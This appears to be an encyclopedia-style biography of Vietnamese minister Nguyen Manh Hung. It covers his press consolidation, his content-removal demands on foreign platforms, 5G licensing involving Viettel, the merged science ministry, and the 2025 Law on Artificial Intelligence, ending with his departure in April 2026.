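The press plan that Hung carried out originated before he took office. Prime Minister Phuc signed it on 3 April 2019 on the information minister's proposal, but *Phê duyệt Quy hoạch phát triển và quản lý báo chí* (Prime Minister of Vietnam, 2019) cites Party opinions dating back to March 2015. The plan barred state-owned corporations from owning printed newspapers or magazines and allowed each licensed religious body one magazine. It limited each province to one radio station and one television station by 2020, according to *Decision 362/QD-TTg 2019 master plan on press development and management* (LuatVietnam, 2019).

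Hanoi Times reported that the government's stated reason was the "rampant establishment" of newspapers, magazines and news sites. The ministry was to direct the changes and the Party's propaganda commission was to supervise them, and Hung held a senior post in both.

Nguyen's *The Press Plan of 2025 and The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* calls the plan one of the most heavy-handed interventions in the media since Vietnam's market reforms began in 1986. Vietnam Insiders, citing an official's presentation, reported that the plan closed 58 newspapers and 115 magazines and affected about 1,500 people. Closures on that scale may also reduce waste, but they leave the Party with fewer outlets to watch.

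In December 2024 the government announced a larger reorganisation. Fulcrum's *Fewer Voices, More Control* attributes it to the administrative reform led by Party chief To Lam. When Hung's ministry merged with the science ministry soon afterwards, another ministry took over press oversight.

Hung told the Assembly in November 2024 that newspapers could not beat social media on speed and should compete on accuracy and verification. He also saw guiding society as their political duty. This expectation was consistent with his Party post and left little room for reporting that challenged the government.

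### Demands to Facebook, Google and TikTok

Foreign platforms were harder to control than newspapers because they needed no Vietnamese press licence and had no Party committee. Hung held that they were welcome if they obeyed Vietnamese law. He told the Assembly in November 2019 that this meant blocking content at the government's request for "the country's security". The ministry sent the companies lists of posts, videos and accounts that it considered illegal and published the share they removed.

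| Company or service | 2019 | October 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 70–75% | 95% | 94% |
| Google (mainly YouTube) | 80–85% | 90% | 91% |
| TikTok | no figure | no figure | 93% |

Facebook's rate rose after its service slowed in early 2020. Facebook keeps copies of popular material on servers inside Vietnam so that users do not have to fetch it from abroad. Two sources at the company told Reuters that state-owned telecom companies took these servers offline from mid-February to early April, in a report carried by VOA as *Facebook Agreed to Censor Posts After Vietnam Slowed Traffic, say Sources*. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), traffic then had to use international cables, which became overloaded and slowed the internet more generally.

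State media blamed maintenance on undersea cables. The Facebook sources said the servers came back only after the company promised to restrict much more "anti-state" content. Facebook confirmed that it had reluctantly agreed to restrict material the government considered illegal to keep its services available. The foreign ministry, Viettel and VNPT did not answer Reuters' questions. The Reuters report does not show who gave the order or what part Hung played, but his ministry gained most directly from the result.

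Compliance rates don't show how much the ministry's demands grew. Facebook removed 2,036 posts in the first ten months of 2020, already six times as many as in 2019, according to Hanoi Times' *Vietnam hardens crackdown on toxic media content, with Facebook, Google concessions* (2020). In 2024 it removed 8,463 posts, 349 accounts and 153 pages, according to VietNamNet. Facebook's compliance rate had barely changed since 2020, so the ministry must have been requesting about four times as many removals. TikTok removed fewer items, but they included 294 accounts that together had posted more than 94,000 videos.

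The ministry described its targets as fake, harmful or defamatory information, and some plainly fit that description. In 2020 they included accounts impersonating the health ministry during the pandemic, and in 2024 the government's reporting site received 434 complaints about financial scams. But Hung also counted "propaganda against the Party and the State" as bad information, a category that can include ordinary criticism.

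Amnesty International's *Let Us Breathe!* (2020) contains the most detailed criticism. Amnesty interviewed 31 activists, lawyers, journalists and others, and accused Facebook and Google of helping to censor peaceful dissent. It counted 170 prisoners of conscience in Vietnam, 69 of them imprisoned for what they had written online. After the slowdown, the number of restrictions Facebook reported under local law rose from 77 in one reporting period to 834 in the next.

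One of Amnesty's cases concerns a long land dispute between Viettel, Hung's former company, and villagers in Dong Tam, near Hanoi. In January 2020, a clash with security forces left the village leader and three police officers dead. According to Amnesty International's *Viet Nam* (2020), two land-rights activists found that everything they had shared about Dong Tam had disappeared from Facebook without notice. Police arrested both in June. Amnesty does not allege that Hung asked for the removals, but he was the minister in charge of policing online content and had recently run Viettel.

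In the first half of 2024, Facebook's owner, Meta, restricted more than 3,200 items at the request of the information and public security ministries. The restricted items included a report that Vietnamese officials had been accused of sexual assault in New Zealand, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook blocks post on alleged sex assault by Vietnamese officials* (2024). Global Voices' *How tech companies enable censorship in Vietnam* (2024) cites research by Legal Initiatives for Vietnam, which found that companies granted about 90 percent of the government's requests to remove content but largely refused its requests to identify users.

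Decree 147, which took effect on 25 December 2024, made both kinds of refusal harder. Users have to verify their accounts with a phone number or identity card. Platforms have to give that information to the authorities on request and remove illegal content within 24 hours of a government demand. Repeat violations can lead to a block on the whole service, according to ITIF's *Vietnam’s Content Moderation Regulation* (2025).

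Hung told the Assembly that earlier rules had punished only the people who spread false information, while the decree could also penalise the platforms. He argued that companies with millions of users should find and remove harmful material themselves (Vietnam's Ministry of Information and Communications, *Minister calls on social media to auto-remove harmful, false content*, 2024). Many governments make a similar argument, but the objection in Vietnam is that the state decides what is harmful and can imprison the author. Altman-Lupu and Swanton also criticised a provision that lets users request removals, which they saw as an attempt to turn ordinary people into censors (*An analysis of Decree 147 on social media*, 2025).

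### Regulating Viettel

By mid-2024 Viettel held well over half of Vietnam's 124.6 million mobile subscriptions, according to Bell's *5G Comes to Vietnam* (2025). Hung had spent almost three decades at the company or its forerunner, so any decision he made about the mobile market could raise suspicions that he was favouring Viettel.

The award of 5G frequencies is the best-documented test. In March 2024 Viettel became the first operator to receive a licence, for the band from 2500 to 2600 megahertz. VNPT received 3700 to 3800 megahertz later that month, and MobiFone received 3800 to 3900 in July. All three had the same amount of spectrum, but Viettel's was more useful for wide coverage because radio waves travel farther at lower frequencies, so an operator needs fewer stations.

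Viettel opened its 5G network on 15 October 2024 with more than 6,500 stations, and had 4 million users by late December. The ministry's deadline for ending service to 2G-only handsets was also in October. VNPT launched 5G on 20 December, and MobiFone planned to start in the first half of 2025. Viettel and VNPT had received their licences in the same month, so the order in which the ministry issued licences does not explain Viettel's lead. Viettel moved faster, as it had with 4G. MobiFone has more grounds for complaint, because it had to wait until July for its licence.

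All three had been testing 5G since 2020, and many Asian countries had the service well before Vietnam. The delay is some evidence against favouritism, because Viettel was best placed to profit from an early start. The launch was only a partial success for "Make in Vietnam", because Viettel bought equipment for 22 provinces from the Finnish company Nokia. Nokia said the equipment was manufactured in Vietnam, but the technology was foreign.

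Other policies helped Viettel more clearly. Nguyen and Nguyen report that the state asked it to build digital platforms and gave it preferential treatment and funding for rural 5G. They add that a 2025 pilot scheme to subsidise 5G networks "clearly benefits Viettel", the country's leading 5G provider. In their view, political supervision keeps state companies from abusing such privileges, but they warn that relying too heavily on these companies could crowd out private ones. The 2020 digital programme let telecom operators offer mobile payments, an opportunity for all three but most valuable to Viettel, which had the most customers.

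Hung also imposed costs on his former company. In 2019, according to People's Army Newspaper, he told deputies that operators would have to buy back SIM cards on sale without proper registration, and that any that failed to do so could not offer new services such as mobile payments. The rule applied to every operator, but Viettel, as the largest, presumably had the most cards to recover. Improperly registered SIM cards remained a problem, and a new crackdown in 2023 cut subscriptions nationwide by 2.5 percent.

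Estimates of Viettel's share in 2018 differ so widely that it is hard to tell whether the share grew while Hung was minister. Together, the three big state operators held 95.8 percent of subscriptions in mid-2024, only two percentage points less than at the end of 2016.

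## Head of the merged science ministry and the AI law, 2025 to 2026

On the morning of 18 February 2025, the National Assembly approved a smaller government in which a re-formed Ministry of Science and Technology would take over most of the information ministry's work. Deputies approved Hung as its minister that afternoon, and the merged ministry began work on 1 March.

### Two ministries become one

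The old science ministry had handled nuclear energy, intellectual property, technical standards, product quality and technology transfer, all of which appear in the Ministry of Justice's list of the ministry's legislation. The information ministry contributed telecoms, information technology and the digital transformation programme, so Hung continued to regulate Viettel. He stopped supervising newspapers because press and publishing went to the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism.

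The new ministry had 26 departments, 16 fewer than the two old ministries combined, according to *Nguyen Manh Hung appointed Minister of Science and Technology* (2025), from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology. It had 1,072 civil servants and 2,312 "public employees", a category that covers the staff of state institutes and similar bodies. The ministry called the merger a 38.1 percent reduction in size, but that figure is the drop in the number of departments, which can be merged without cutting staff.

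The merger also left two ministers for one post. On 17 February the Politburo made the science minister, Huynh Thanh Dat, a deputy head of the Party's propaganda and mass mobilisation commission. The ministry's account gives no reason for choosing Hung over Dat. Hung's background suited the job, since the Party had just tied science policy to digital transformation and he had run the government's digital programme since 2020. He had already promoted the new ministry at the information ministry's review meeting for 2024, describing it as the central force for carrying out Resolution 57.

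### Resolution 57 and paying for research

In Resolution 57, issued on 22 December 2024, the Politburo decided to make science, technology, innovation and digital transformation the main source of growth. In *Nghị quyết về đột phá phát triển khoa học, công nghệ* (2024), it called these fields decisive for any country's development and judged Vietnam's progress in them still slow. To Lam, the Party's general secretary, heads the committee that oversees the programme, which Hung's ministry was carrying out. His personal leadership must have helped the ministry in its dealings with other ministries and made any failure more conspicuous.

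A deputy listed some of the Party's targets during the Assembly's debate on AI, according to Việt Nam News' *National Assembly sets legal framework to guide responsible AI growth*. They included keeping Vietnam among Southeast Asia's top three countries for innovation, creating at least five world-class digital technology firms, and raising the digital economy to about 20 percent of GDP. The government had set the same target for the digital economy in 2020, and Vietnam was already close to it.

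Hung wanted to reform research to help the economy grow. He argued that science, technology and innovation could lift Vietnam out of the middle-income trap, in which wages become too high for low-cost manufacturing while local technology is still too weak to compete with rich countries. He wanted Vietnam to meet its own technological needs and then export high-tech products, as it already exported farm produce, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology.

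He compared the change to Resolution 10, the farm reform of the 1980s that let households keep more of what they grew. "Resolution 10 liberated labor; Resolution 57 liberates creativity," he said. In his view, both reforms meant that the state should set the objective, leave the method to the people doing the work and let them profit from it.

The comparison works best for research that ends in a product. A harvest comes every season and anyone can weigh it, while a physicist may work for ten years and show that a promising idea is wrong, which is useful but earns no money. An official who stops controlling how researchers work also needs another way to tell an honest failure from wasted money.

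On 19 February, the day after it approved Hung, the Assembly passed Resolution 193, which allows pilot schemes under special rules for science and digital transformation. The Law on Science, Technology and Innovation followed on 27 June and took effect on 1 October. It provides the basis for "sandboxes", in which companies test new technology under official supervision, and the AI law later relied on it for such trials. Hung's preference for looser control is clearest in the national AI fund that the AI law created. The fund may accept the risk of failure, pay out as a project progresses and spend without being bound by the budget year. In 2025 the ministry also took laws on the digital technology industry, nuclear energy, standards, product quality and intellectual property through the Assembly.

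### Why Vietnam passed a separate AI law

In March 2025 Hung told his officials to put AI at the centre of the ministry's work and to use AI assistants more themselves, according to BAVUTEX's *Lấy AI làm trọng tâm của KH&CN, đổi mới sáng tạo* (2025). He also called for tax incentives for research spending and wanted a mass digital skills campaign to start that month.

The ministry's first general rules on AI were a chapter of the Law on the Digital Technology Industry, which the Assembly passed in June 2025. The Assembly replaced that chapter six months later. According to Việt Nam News' *NA Standing Committee debates draft Law on Artificial Intelligence*, the Assembly's chairman, Tran Thanh Man, acknowledged the chapter but argued that Vietnam still needed a comprehensive framework for developing and using AI. That may be true, but the same argument applied in June, and companies that had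 prepared for the first rules had to start again.

The Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence, No. 134/2025/QH15, on 10 December 2025. VnExpress' *National Assembly passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 429 of 434 deputies voted in favour. It gave the approval rate as 90.7 percent, which must again be a share of the full membership. The law took effect on 1 March 2026.

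Hung first cited the Party's wishes to explain the AI law's urgency. He called it "an urgent requirement to institutionalise the Politburo's resolutions" in Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam’s first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025), then mentioned AI's effects on the economy, security and human rights.

The drafters of the AI law borrowed from abroad. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the law's safeguards for high-risk systems to the European Union and South Korea, and its industry promotion measures to Japan. *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, finds that many of the concepts come directly from the EU's AI Act.

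### What Hung told the Assembly

Hung presented the bill to the Assembly's Standing Committee in mid-November and to the full Assembly on 21 November. In its submission, the government warned that deepfakes could spread false news, defamation and fraud, and that autonomous weapons raised ethical and legal problems worldwide, according to Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology's *The Law on Artificial Intelligence must ensure four key pillars* (2025). The government also argued that laws tend to fall behind technology, and that the gaps widen the longer a government waits.

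The law does little about autonomous weapons because it exempts AI that serves only defence, security or cryptography. Hung told deputies that these fields had their own management arrangements. The exemption presumably also covers systems that the police use only for security work. As a result, the public rules do not apply to some of the uses where a mistake could do the most harm.

Hung's principle was that AI must serve people, not replace them, and that people must supervise important decisions. Article 4 of the final law is stricter, requiring people to keep control of, and be able to intervene in, every decision and action of an AI system. Taken literally, this would apply to a spam filter. The article on government use, which is easier to follow, keeps officials responsible for decisions they make in reliance on an AI system's output.

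Hung also presented the bill as a way to protect "digital sovereignty" and make Vietnam more competitive, continuing his earlier campaign for domestic technology. The final law commits the state to building shared computing capacity and language models for Vietnamese and the country's minority languages. It also provides small firms with vouchers for computing power, data and technical advice, and gives AI products preference in public purchasing. Important AI applications in essential fields must run on national AI infrastructure, which can include company-owned facilities. The prime minister decides which applications this covers, and a long list would bring steady business to large domestic operators such as Viettel.

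He described regulation and growth as two goals that the law had to balance. Nguyen Thanh Hai, who chairs the Assembly's science committee, objected to the word "balance". Her committee held that the two were not opposites, because clear and effective regulation helps an industry develop, and that the ministry should speak of harmonising them. The final law requires controls proportionate to risk. *First-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence approved* (2025), from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, still described the aim as a balance between controlling risk and promoting innovation.

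### Risk classes and duties

Hung presented a draft AI law with four classes of risk, but the law the National Assembly passed, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), has three.

| Class | What it covers | Before use | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Systems that could do significant damage to life, health, rights, the public interest or national security | Classification file, notice to the ministry and conformity assessment | Regular inspections, and more if there are signs of a violation |
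| Medium | Systems that could confuse, influence or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI or its output | Classification file and notice to the ministry | Reports, spot checks or independent assessment |
| Low | Everything else | Self-classification only | After an incident or complaint, or when safety requires it |

The final law dropped the draft's "unacceptable" risk class. It kept most of the class's contents as a list of banned purposes, such as deceiving people with fake or simulated persons to cause serious harm, or exploiting the weaknesses of children, the elderly or disabled people. The draft had also banned any system capable of severe and irreparable harm, whatever its purpose. The final law classifies such a system as high risk and allows a company to sell it if it passes the assessment.

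Another banned purpose is making or spreading fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order. The law does not define "fake", and Hung's previous ministry treated propaganda against the state as harmful information, so officials could plausibly use this ban against critics as well as fraudsters.

Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, whether or not it built the system. The provider chooses the risk class and can ask the ministry for guidance if unsure. Users must be able to tell when they are dealing with AI, and providers must put machine-readable marks on the sound, images and video their systems generate. A "deployer", a business that uses AI in its work, must visibly label deepfakes of real people and events. Films and works of art can carry the label in a way that does not spoil them.

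Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can intervene. A conformity assessment checks whether they have done so. A registered outside body must assess systems on a list that the prime minister draws up, while providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact in Vietnam, and also a commercial presence or authorised representative if its system is on that list.

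The law requires less of others. Developers, who design or train AI systems and control their methods, data or parameters, must help keep those systems safe. After a serious incident, they must repair, suspend or withdraw the system and inform the authorities. Ordinary users of a high-risk system must follow its instructions, avoid interfering with its functions and report incidents to the deployer.

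If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone has followed the rules, the deployer compensates the victim. The deployer can then recover the money from the provider or developer, but only if they have agreed to this. A patient harmed by a hospital's AI system, for example, can claim from the hospital without finding out who trained the model, but the hospital may have little power to negotiate such an agreement with a large foreign supplier.

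The science ministry leads enforcement. Providers notify it through a single online portal, and other ministries and the provinces supervise AI within their own areas. The authorities can order a company to reclassify, suspend or withdraw a system, and violators face fines or prosecution. The law lets the government set the fines. It also makes the minister responsible for issuing a national ethics framework, which organisations are encouraged but not required to adopt. The ministry that enforces the AI law must also promote AI, and a slow or expensive approval would count against its growth targets.

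### Objections and the first months

Hai's committee supported the bill but wanted substantial additions, according to the Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The drafters accepted some of them. The committee had pointed out that the bill did not cover the use of AI in research, such as designing proteins or finding new materials. The final law promotes such research and requires it to respect scientific ethics.

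The committee had less success with foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on. It asked for rules covering their makers and the platforms that distribute them. The final law mentions these models mainly as something for the state to fund, and places no special duties on the companies that make them.

The committee also warned that a high-risk system could cause a serious technical or security incident while a company was still testing it internally. But the law only requires a system to be classified and assessed before it goes into use, so a company can test a dangerous system for months without notifying the ministry. The law also does not address the committee's concern about jobs in any general way. It requires impact assessments only from public bodies, and only for systems that are high risk or significantly affect rights, fairness or the public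 interest.

Others worried about overlap and unclear definitions. One deputy, Nguyen Thi Tuyet Nga, wanted clearer terms so that the bill would not cover the same research as the new science law. The main reply was that this was a framework law, which sets principles and leaves the detail to later rules. The committee accepted this approach, though it expected the law would soon need amending. Man told the drafters to "build, review, upgrade, and learn as we go".

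About half of the law's 35 articles leave details to the government, including the criteria for each risk class. This makes the law easier to update, but it left companies little time to learn what it meant. In February 2026, a few weeks before the law took effect, Baker McKenzie (2026) found that it contained many discrepancies and vague points that the government still had to clarify. For example, the law's treatment of trade secrets leaves it unclear whether an inspector may demand source code. Providers do not have to disclose source code when they explain their systems to officials, but another article requires officials to keep any source code they receive confidential.

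The law has had limited practical effect in 2026 because it gives existing AI systems time to adapt. Those in health, education and finance have until 1 September 2027 to comply, and others have until 1 March 2027. They can keep running in the meantime unless the authorities find that they could do serious damage. New systems have had to comply since March 2026. Hung was in charge for less than six weeks after that requirement began, so his successor will decide how strictly the ministry enforces the law.

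### Departure in April 2026

Hung lost his seat on the Central Committee when the Party elected a new committee at its congress in January 2026. On 3 April he received the Independence Order, third class, a state decoration for long service. The Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology's *Minister Nguyen Manh Hung and Party and State leaders honored with prestigious* (2026), the official record of the ceremony, listed him with members of the outgoing committee, separately from recipients who still had seats. Dat, the science minister he had replaced, received the same decoration and was listed in the same group.

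Without that seat, Hung was unlikely to stay in the next government. On 8 April, at the first session of a newly elected National Assembly, deputies approved Vu Hai Quan as minister for the term to 2031. Quan was a member of the new committee and had been Hung's permanent deputy minister, according to the Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology.

The official accounts give no reason for Hung's departure. Age is the most likely one, since he was 63 and the Party applies age limits to most candidates for the committee. He probably did not leave in disgrace, because the prime minister and a senior Party official presented his medal five days before his successor took over. Hung's predecessor at the information ministry, by contrast, had left under suspension.

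He handed over the ministry on 9 April. Hoang (2026), in *Transfer of responsibilities for the Minister of Science and Technology*, called him a former member of the Central Committee. Hung credited the ministry's staff with the achievements of his nearly eight years in government and asked them to forgive his shortcomings. He had treated them as family, with "a balance of strictness and tolerance". He again told officials to judge every action by what it did for the public, business, growth and national defence.

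Quan praised him as the "captain" who had led the ministry through the merger and the first phase of Resolution 57, and hoped he would continue to give strategic advice. Hoang mentions no new post for him.
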